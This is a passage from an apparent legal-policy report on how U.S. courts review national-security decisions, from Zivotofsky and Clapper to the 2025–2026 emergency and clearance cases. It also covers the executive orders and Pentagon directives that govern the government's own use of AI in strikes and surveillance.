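The family's best precedent was *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a passport. In 2002 Congress let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth. The State Department refused to do it because the United States took no position on who owned the city. Menachem Zivotofsky, born there that October, sued through his parents, and the lower courts called the dispute a political question. Eight of the nine justices disagreed. Zivotofsky was asking whether a statute gave him a right and whether that statute was constitutional, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "a familiar judicial exercise". He did not ask judges to decide whether Jerusalem belonged to Israel.

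Zivotofsky got a ruling because of the passport law, but he lost. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the law because it intruded on the President's exclusive power to recognise foreign governments.

If an autonomous weapon fired on a wedding without any officer's approval, a survivor might sue in Washington. Claiming that the software mistook the guests for fighters would repeat the factory owners' argument, and she would almost certainly lose as they did. She could make a new argument, that the court has no presidential decision to respect because no person chose the target. This has some merit, but the government would answer that commanders decided to use the weapon, where to send it and what sort of target it should attack. A court that refuses to second-guess a strike is unlikely to second-guess those choices.

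If the Pentagon had a policy requiring human approval and ignored it, Judge Brown's reasoning in the Yemeni family's case would probably defeat a lawsuit over the violation as well.

An act of Congress requiring approval would help her much more. Griffith accepted in his opinion that judges may decide whether the executive has disobeyed a statute, even in foreign affairs. But the statute's exceptions would matter a great deal. When the State Department lists a foreign terrorist organisation, the D.C. Circuit will check whether the group is foreign and whether it has engaged in terrorism. It will not check whether the terrorism threatens national security, although the statute requires that too. If Congress banned unapproved strikes "except against a threat to national security", the government could invoke the exception and the court might well refuse to review whether it applied.

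She would also need a law that lets her sue. Kavanaugh reviewed the existing ones in the factory case. The Tort Claims Act does not cover harm abroad. The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue over violations of international law, but nobody has used it successfully against the United States or its officials. The torture victims' statute applies to American officials only in the unusual case where they act under foreign law. Congress would have to create a new right to sue, and the government would then challenge that law as unconstitutional. Kavanaugh thought that a law regulating a President's short bombing campaign in self-defence might well be unconstitutional.

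Autonomous weapons would strengthen Brown's objection, because a single decision to field the software could lead to thousands of strikes. But the factory ruling would still bind any D.C. Circuit panel.

### Prisoners got a hearing

Military detainees did much better in court. They mainly used habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner.

American allies in Afghanistan captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, in 2001. The military held him in a naval prison without charge, and its evidence that he had fought for the Taliban was a short statement from a Pentagon official. An appeals court found this sufficient. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), eight of the nine justices rejected the claim that the executive could hold a citizen indefinitely with no meaningful review. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's leading opinion required the government to tell him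 the factual basis for his detention and give him a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. Her opinion would allow hearsay and a presumption that the government's evidence was correct, as long as Hamdi could rebut it. A few months later the government sent him to Saudi Arabia.

The Supreme Court decided *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) on the basis of a statute. Salim Hamdan had been bin Laden's driver, and President George W. Bush wanted a special military commission to try him, under rules that allowed it to exclude him while it heard some of the evidence. The Court held, 5–3, that these commissions violated the Geneva Conventions and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the act of Congress that governs military trials. Within months Congress authorised new commissions and barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from seeking habeas corpus. The Court struck down that bar,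 5–4, in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas only in a rebellion or an invasion, and some of the prisoners had already been held for six years.

In the detention cases, the government made much the same arguments about war and expertise as it made about air strikes. But a prisoner can easily show an injury, and a judge can remedy it by ordering his release. The Constitution also expressly protects habeas corpus, and Griffith relied on this to explain why courts review detention but not missile strikes. Bates added that a judge in a detention case reviews something the government has already done, while al-Aulaqi's father wanted to control what it did next. Brown observed that a lethal strike spares the government the trial, appeals and habeas petitions that come with a living prisoner.

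Even when detainees got a hearing, judges could defer to the government's evidence. In 2010 a district judge ordered the release of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni at Guantánamo, because he did not trust the intelligence report at the centre of the case. The D.C. Circuit threw out that order the next year in *Latif v. Obama*. Judge Brown's opinion held that judges should presume that officials had accurately recorded what a prisoner told them unless the prisoner could show otherwise. Latif died at Guantánamo in 2012. The same presumption could be a serious obstacle for a survivor of an AI strike who says that nobody approved it when the military's log shows that an officer did.

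### Deference on facts about speech

American judges usually examine limits on speech closely, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court deferred to the government's account of the danger. A federal law made it a crime to give "material support" to listed terrorist organisations, and the government read it to cover training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. They could sue without waiting for an arrest, partly because the government had already charged about 150 people under the law.

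The Court ruled against them, 6–3. Roberts wrote that the justices did not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means, but gave weight to its factual judgement that even peaceful help frees a group's money for violence, lends it legitimacy and strains relations with allies such as Turkey. He did not require detailed proof, because the government was trying to prevent harms it could not easily predict. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, wanted evidence that teaching a group to petition the United Nations leads to attacks.

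Roberts separated law from fact, but in this case the factual judgement largely decided the legal question. If a court accepts that a kind of speech helps terrorists, it has little left to weigh against restricting it. A vendor that publicly objects to a military use of its AI could face the same problem if officials call its objections a security risk.

### Proving that someone is listening

The plaintiffs in *Holder* knew what the law forbade them to do, but people who suspect surveillance often cannot tell whether they have been monitored.

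In 2008 Congress allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause to suspect each one. A group of lawyers and human rights, labour and media organisations sued the same day. They regularly talked with people the government was likely to target, such as clients it had linked to terrorism. They said the threat of interception was forcing them to fly abroad to speak in person. An appeals court ruled that they could sue because they had shown a reasonable likelihood of interception.

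The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) reversed that, 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and counted the guesses on which the plaintiffs' case rested:

1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would do so under this law, though it had other ways to listen.
3. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would allow it.
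4. The interception would succeed.
5. It would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

As in the 2024 abortion-drug case, the plaintiffs' own spending did not count as an injury. The Court also said it examines standing with special rigour when asked to hold another branch's actions unconstitutional, and that it has often found no standing in intelligence cases.

The plaintiffs had to guess at each step mainly because the government had classified the facts. They could not learn whom it was targeting without a court order, which they could not get without standing. Alito said the programme could still be reviewed, because prosecutors who used evidence from it would have to notify the defendant, who could then challenge the surveillance. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving that notice, and the Justice Department began to do so in October 2013.

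In June 2013, less than four months after the ruling, *The Guardian* published a secret order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. According to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*, it directed the phone company Verizon to hand over call details every day. The government admitted that the order was genuine, so the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, no longer had to guess whether its records were in the collection. It sued within a week.

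Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand records only if it showed that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation", according to EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The government argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because some of them might one day prove useful. In 2015 three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, unanimously rejected that argument, without deferring to the executive's reading of the statute. Judge Gerard Lynch called the argument "unprecedented and unwarranted", as quoted in The Intercept's *Appellate Court Rules NSA's Bulk Collection Phone Records Illegal* (2015). The judges did not decide the constitutional question, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

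*ACLU v. Clapper* is the nearest precedent for a rule against mass surveillance with AI, and it is partly encouraging. The court relied on a few ordinary words in a statute to rule against a programme that had run for years and that the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved. The remedy was much weaker. The judges declined to order an immediate halt because section 215 was about to expire. Congress then replaced the programme with a narrower one and allowed 180 days for the change, and in October the same court refused to stop the collection during that period. Judge Sack noted in a separate opinion that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by amending the statute, though it would have to do so in public.

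### When everyone already knows

Leaked documents helped the Wikimedia Foundation less than they had helped the ACLU. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the Snowden leaks to argue that the National Security Agency was copying its internet traffic. An appeals court let the suit go forward in 2017 but ended it in 2021, because the government said that it could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

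The Supreme Court made this kind of defence easier in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two of its former contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland, where he said the agency had held him. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA ran a secret prison there, and newspapers had written about it for years. Most of the justices still upheld the government's claim of privilege. Breyer reasoned that testimony from the CIA's own contractors would amount to official confirmation, and that foreign intelligence services might stop cooperating if they could not trust the agency to keep such arrangements secret. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the information was no longer secret.

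A plaintiff may have a newspaper report, or even a foreign court's findings, about an AI surveillance system and still be unable to make the government admit that the system exists. The Verizon case went differently partly because the government chose to acknowledge its order.

The day after the Zubaydah ruling, the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). The FBI had sent a paid informant into mosques in southern California, and three Muslim men sued, alleging it had spied on them because of their religion. The government claimed the state secrets privilege. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, lets a judge review surveillance records in private and decide whether the surveillance was legal. An appeals court held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in part because the act never mentions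 the privilege, and sent the case back without deciding whether the men's claims could survive it. If Congress wants a ban on AI surveillance to hold up in court, it should name the privilege in the text and say how a judge should review the secret evidence instead.

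## 2018 to 2026: when courts accept or test the executive's stated reasons

Most people who sued over drone strikes and wiretaps lost before any judge examined the government's reasons. Plaintiffs who get that far usually rely on the APA, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency action. The Supreme Court defined that standard in a case about seat belts.

### What an agency has to explain

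In 1977 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. In 1981, under a new President, its safety agency dropped the requirement. The agency said it could no longer predict that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers had decided to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars and passengers could permanently detach most of those belts. Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, sued.

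In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why, if automatic seat belts would not work, it did not require airbags instead. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. An agency fails this test if it relies on considerations that Congress did not intend, overlooks an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not substitute their own policy or supply a reason the agency never gave.

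A lawsuit under this standard usually runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff identifies a final decision by an agency. A complaint about how the agency runs a programme in general is not enough.
2. The agency hands over the record, meaning the papers it had in front of it when it decided. Officials do not normally testify unless the plaintiff makes a strong showing of bad faith.
3. The judge decides what the statute means.
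4. The judge compares the agency's explanation with the record.
5. If the explanation fails, the judge sets the decision aside, and the agency may try again. It can reach the same result if it explains it better.

The APA does not cover every government decision about AI. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency", so nobody can use the act to challenge the President's own orders. The act also exempts "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", so a survivor of an AI strike in a war zone could not bring a *State Farm* claim against the officers who launched it. Someone whose location records the FBI bought could bring one if she could show standing and identify a final decision to challenge.

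*State Farm* also makes it harder to repeal a rule carelessly. If the Pentagon adopted a formal rule requiring human approval of strikes and later withdrew it, a court might demand an explanation. But someone harmed by the withdrawal would have to sue, as the insurers did in *State Farm*, and the explanation would not have to be especially good. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part in that case, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider. In 2009 the Court added that an agency need not convince judges that its new policy is better than the old one.

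### What *Loper Bright* left to agencies

Since *Loper Bright*, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means at the third of these steps. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and Chief Justice Roberts's opinion mentions statutes that do so by letting the agency define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far the discretion extends and, within those limits, asks only whether the agency reasoned properly. If Congress banned "indiscriminate surveillance, as the Secretary may define it", the Secretary would get back most of the deference that *Loper Bright* took away.

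Courts also largely leave facts and policy choices to agencies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a planned railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an environmental study should cover. Courts would probably defer in a similar way to an agency's decision about how to test a targeting system and how much testing is enough.

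The *Loper Bright* majority did not discuss whether statutes on defence or foreign affairs deserve special treatment. Government lawyers can argue that deference in those fields comes from the President's constitutional powers and never depended on *Chevron*. Their opponents can point to the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and makes no exception for security. So far the cases favour the opponents, since judges mostly interpreted the statutes independently in the emergency cases of 2025 and 2026.

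### A travel ban and a census form

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the two leading opinions on whether judges should believe the executive's stated reasons. He wrote them a year apart, and they support different answers.

As a candidate, Donald Trump called for a complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States. In September 2017, as President, he restricted entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, after officials reported that those governments shared too little information to vet travelers properly. A federal statute lets the President suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm the country's interests. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4 in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause". On the religious discrimination claim, he considered the campaign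 statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible explanation other than hostility to Muslims. He found that it did, because several departments had reviewed the countries and some Muslim-majority ones had come off the list.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted a trial judge to find out whether officials were really granting the case-by-case waivers the government had promised. A court could examine a promise of human supervision over an AI system in the same way.

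The other case began in March 2018, when Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that he had then contacted the Attorney General himself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Roberts joined the four liberal justices to hold that the Voting Rights Act reason was contrived. He also joined the conservatives to hold that the evidence would have supported a decision to ask the question. The Court rejected the decision only because of the contrived reason, and the administration soon gave up on the question.

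Part of the difference is that Trump signed the travel ban himself, so the challengers could not use the APA in the ordinary way, while Ross headed an agency and had to justify his decision on a record. An executive that wants to avoid scrutiny of its reasons therefore has some reason to have the President sign. Neither case settles what a court should do when an agency cites security but the record suggests another reason.

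*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Just Security, 2026) proposes a way to fill that gap. A judge would first ask whether the government had made an operational decision, such as which software to run on a military network, or had imposed a legal sanction. The judge would still defer to operational decisions, as in *Trump v. Hawaii*, but would scrutinize sanctions as in the census case, checking whether the punishment fits the stated risk and whether the record supports the stated reason. The main example is the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A California judge found that the stated reason was likely a pretext, but Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel later accepted the security justification.

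Justice Clarence Thomas had already attacked this kind of review in the census case, in a partial dissent that Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh joined. He said the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Courts normally presume that officials act honestly. Politics plays some part in almost every big decision, and opponents can always search emails for a bad motive. Thomas warned that a judge who distrusted an administration could read a conspiracy into innocent facts. His argument is strong, especially in defence, where a hostile judge might delay something urgent.

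Roberts had partly answered it. He accepted that officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and objected only because the sole reason Ross gave appeared to be invented. The *Just Security* proposal narrows the inquiry further, to punishments and to the record. But a narrower inquiry is easier to avoid, and an official who gives two reasons, one of them true, will probably pass.

The proposal would also do little for either of the two AI rules. A vendor that loses its contracts for objecting to surveillance has suffered something like a punishment, but the person under surveillance has not, so a court following the proposal would treat the decision to watch that person as operational and defer to the executive.

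### A ban that the government won and did not enforce

In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American business. The government said that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans. It had no public proof that China had done so, and TikTok called the risk speculative. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices gave substantial deference to the government's prediction, as the Court had in *Holder*, and said that Congress did not have to wait for the harm to occur. They did not rely on the government's classified evidence, a choice Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion.

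Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement by executive order, for about a year in all, until a new joint venture took over the American app. The statute did not provide for most of those delays. The episode suggests that a clear statute is not enough to bind the executive. Congress had passed the ban by large majorities and every justice had upheld it, but nobody with standing sued to make the executive enforce it.

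### Is a gang an invading army?

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a President detain and remove a foreign enemy's citizens during a declared war, or when a foreign government attempts an "invasion or predatory incursion". On March 14, 2025, Trump declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was carrying out such an invasion, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. His order covered every Venezuelan member aged 14 or over who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. According to Vladeck, a law professor, the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the declaration.

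The next day Chief Judge James Boasberg, of the federal district court in Washington, ordered a stop to the removals. Planes already in the air did not turn back. On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted his orders, 5–4, ruling that the prisoners should have filed habeas petitions where the government was holding them. But it also required the government to give each prisoner notice and enough time to go to court. Less than two weeks later the government seemed about to remove men from northern Texas without adequate notice or time, and the justices blocked it in an overnight order.

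A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, ruled on the main question in September 2025. By Vladeck's account, it held the proclamation unlawful chiefly because the gang's conduct, without at least some military action, was not an invasion or a predatory incursion. The panel disagreed with the President about what those words meant, so it could rule without deciding whether he had described the gang accurately.

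That ruling lasted four weeks, until the full court agreed to rehear the case, which erased the panel's opinion. The full court dismissed the appeal on August 13, 2026. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, explained that the government had by then removed all three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, so the court could no longer help them. At the hearing, neither side's lawyers could say for certain where the third man was.

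Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have ruled for the President anyway. In his view, foreign governments do use migration as a weapon, as administrations of both parties have warned, and judges must defer when a President declares an invasion. Such deference is partly sensible, because a country should not have to prove to a judge that it is under attack before it responds. But if the declaration also settles what "invasion" means, a President can use the 1798 act whenever he calls something an invasion, and Congress's limits on the act have no effect.

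The litigation set no binding precedent, but Vladeck considers it a practical success because, as far as the public record shows, the government has removed nobody under the act since March 15, 2025. Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a separate proclamation of an invasion lets the government deport people quickly at the border and stop them from seeking asylum.

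### Troops in Chicago and tariffs on toys

In October 2025 Trump took control of about 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, saying protesters near Chicago were obstructing immigration officers. He relied on a statute that applies when the President is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". The trial judge doubted the government's descriptions of the protests and ruled against it. On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court also ruled against the government, but on a point of law. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, so the statute would apply only where soldiers could legally enforce the law. The government had not identified any law that let them do so in Illinois. Three justices dissented. The decision was interim, and Trump said a week later that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and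 Portland.

California's case shows how much it can matter whether judges focus on the president's view of events or on his legal authority. In June 2025 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Trump keep National Guard troops in Los Angeles, reasoning that judges should defer heavily to his view of events. In October 2026 a split panel of the same court found that he had lacked the authority to order the deployment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

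The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The justices did not question whether the emergencies were real. Trump announced new tariffs the same day under a 1974 law, which caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

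A judge who rules on the words of a statute can stop a President without accusing him of lying or claiming to know more than he does about gangs or drug smuggling. That helps explain why the executive often lost on the law in these cases, though it seldom loses on the facts. Judges could enforce a statute requiring human approval of strikes in the same way, unless it made an exception for emergencies. The tariff ruling and the Supreme Court's Guard ruling give judges little help in deciding whether an emergency exists.

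These defeats were not typical of the period. The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions significantly expanded presidential power, according to Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court*.

### Lawyers who lost their clearances

When the administration took security clearances from lawyers, it made a broader claim than it had in the emergency cases. In 2025 Trump signed orders against several large law firms, some of which had represented his opponents. The orders suspended the firms' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) records that some firms made deals with the administration. The four that sued, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, all won in the district court.

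The motive was easy to prove in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025). Judge John Bates, who had dismissed the suit over the plan to kill al-Aulaqi, wrote that the executive order against the firm "makes no bones about why it chose its target": the firm's causes, its clients and a lawyer it had once employed. When the government admits its reason in this way, a court only has to decide whether that reason is lawful.

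The government's main defence was therefore that judges had no authority to question the President's reasons. In its appeal, it complained of "lower courts encroaching on the constitutional power of the President", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the hearing in May 2026, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a President could revoke someone's security clearance because of race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision.

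In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit extended *Egan*, the case of the Navy labourer, to constitutional claims by an FBI employee who had lost his clearance and his job. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the judges distinguished *Webster*, which had let such claims proceed, because that case concerned an agency head's statutory power to fire people. The extension has some legal logic, because a judge who cannot decide whether someone should be trusted with secrets would find it hard to conclude that the executive would have trusted that person but for a bad motive.

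Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia got around this in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Mark Zaid, a lawyer, had held a clearance for over two decades and had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 he sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news report said that Trump planned to revoke his clearance, and in March a presidential memorandum revoked it. The Director of National Intelligence later agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun".

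Ali accepted that judges cannot review the executive's prediction about whether a person will keep secrets. But the D.C. Circuit had held in 1993 that they can review the methods it uses. The judge in that case pointed out that the government would not be allowed to search employees' homes without warrants just because it was deciding on their clearances. Zaid objected to the agencies' method. They admitted that they had revoked his clearance without the process they gave to other people, and Ali found that nobody had assessed him individually, so there was no expert judgement for a court to defer to. Ali decided that he could hear the case and that Zaid was likely to succeed. Law&Crime quotes his conclusion that losing a clearance was "more than sufficient" to count as retaliation for protected speech.

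Under Ali's reasoning, a government that takes more care over appearances may fare better. On appeal, Judge Neomi Rao asked what would happen if a President cancelled the usual procedures and then made an individual decision himself. Law&Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* reports that Zaid's lawyer said a court could still ask how the President had made the decision, while Rao insisted that courts cannot review the substance of a revocation. If she is right, a two-page assessment might have protected the revocation. A vendor that lost access to classified work after criticising a military use of AI could have the same difficulty challenging the decision.

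Congress could probably change this. In *Lee* the D.C. Circuit said that judges had no workable standard for clearance decisions "at least absent congressional action". The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, took a slightly softer view in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the court still applied *Egan* but did not think *Egan* took away a court's jurisdiction. The government may therefore lose the *Egan* defence if it fails to raise it.

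The D.C. Circuit heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's together on May 14, 2026, and the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists Zaid's appeal as awaiting a decision.

### Who benefits when the government loses

Ali's injunction restored one man's clearance. It did not apply to the 14 other people named in the same memorandum, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). The Supreme Court had recently made this kind of limit the general rule.

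On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there unlawfully. Three district judges issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from applying the order to anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that district judges probably lack that power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that Congress had given federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts used in 1789, which did not include universal injunctions. A judge may still give the plaintiff complete relief, but the order may benefit others only if that relief requires it.

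The majority was responding to a real problem, since opponents of a policy could lose in 93 of the 94 district courts and still stop it everywhere by winning in one. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could now keep applying a plainly illegal policy to everyone who had not sued. For surveillance, her concern seems more serious than the majority's because most targets never discover they are being watched.

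Plaintiffs turned to class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire certified a class of affected children and protected all of them. However, a class needs a definition and a representative with an injury. The Texas detainees' appeal ended because the government removed the three men who were suing for the rest before any court had certified the class.

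Vladeck connects that outcome to what the law professor Andrew Coan calls "the appellate void". The government loses in several district courts, does not appeal or makes the appeal moot, and continues the policy elsewhere because no higher court has ruled. The government might not obey an order even in the case where it was issued. Boasberg began criminal contempt proceedings over the planes that did not turn back, and an appeals panel told him to end them in April 2026. *D.C. Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing In Deportation Class Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the full court had thrown out that decision by July and agreed to rehear the dispute.

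The APA may still provide broader relief. It requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges, especially in the D.C. Circuit, have long taken this to mean that they should vacate it, which cancels a rule for everyone. The Justice Department argues that the phrase only requires a judge to ignore the rule in the case at hand. Gorsuch has expressed sympathy for that view, and Kavanaugh has written at length against it. The *CASA* majority left the question open in a footnote. The Supreme Court has, however, limited APA suits by requiring Alien Enemies Act detainees to file habeas petitions instead and by sending many disputes over cancelled grants to a court that mainly awards money.

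Suppose a woman proves that an agency's AI system has been searching purchased location records about her in violation of a statute. After *CASA*, an injunction might require the agency to delete her records but let it keep everyone else's. If the court instead vacated the decision that authorised the system, the agency would have to stop using it on anyone, at least until it made a new decision. But judges sometimes leave a defective decision in force while the agency repairs it, after weighing the seriousness of the error against the disruption of cancelling the decision. On disruption, the agency would argue that switching the system off might let an attack through.

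## 2019 to 2026: executive orders and agency policies on the government's own AI

The woman whose location records the agency searched could rely on a statute. Most limits on the American government's own use of AI are weaker than a statute because the executive branch wrote them and can rewrite them.

### Rules for civilian agencies

President Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, mainly concerned research and the regulation of private companies. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI, except in defence and national security systems. It set nine principles for agencies, such as accuracy and regular monitoring, and required them to list the ways they used AI. Trump cited it with approval in another order in July 2025, and it remains in force.

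President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to write instructions for agencies' use of AI. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 gave agencies until December 2024 to test and monitor any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies also had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them.

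Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must also still assess its impact, keep humans overseeing it and offer a way to appeal. But they no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision, and people who do not know this are unlikely to sue over it.

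An agency can avoid these duties by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, which by statute include systems used for intelligence work, for commanding troops or in weapons. The exemption therefore covers all military strikes that use AI and much of the surveillance. An immigration agency that used AI to search purchased location records would probably still have to comply, but the memorandum would only require it to test and assess the system and would not forbid the searches.

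### What the national security memoranda say about surveillance

Biden covered the exempt systems separately in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI outright. For instance, agencies could not remove humans from the steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons, or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. The word "solely" narrowed the second ban considerably, since an agency that watched a whole city would not be singling out anyone for speaking.

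Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds almost nothing to existing law. If agencies may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and have AI assemble them, as Amodei complained, they may still do so under NSPM-11. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties in practice.

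The government justifies its new memorandum, NSPM-11, by arguing that Biden's bureaucracy slowed the military down while rival countries deployed AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting privacy law. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it, along with an order on AI security issued the same week, as a turn towards caution. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "controllable", but the White House defined that as being able to monitor and correct a system, which a military could do without approving anything in advance.

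The memorandum's most forceful provisions concern vendors. Companies must not be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Waivers of up to a year let an agency keep a vendor it would otherwise have to drop. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, and people outside the government can't invoke any rules in it that they aren't allowed to read.

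### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is older than any of these. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

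That phrase does not require anyone to approve a strike. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the American government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the standard as calling for people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who sends a swarm of drones into a valley, knowing what they will attack, may have exercised enough judgement for the whole swarm.

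The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out how weapons that choose their own targets can be approved. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some human-supervised systems are exempt, such as those that defend a ship or a base against a sudden mass attack. When the revised directive came out, a Pentagon official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

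The review can also be waived. Under the original version, the Deputy Secretary could skip it for an urgent military need, although the weapon still had to pass a legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Outsiders can hardly tell whether these reviews and waivers happen, since DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of autonomous weapons in public.

The directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, police or border agencies, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out. It also excludes cyber operations, mines and any system that is not a weapon. A program that recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the officer readily accepts the recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software that runs the whole process, from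 finding a target to firing on it, as a weapon system in its own right.

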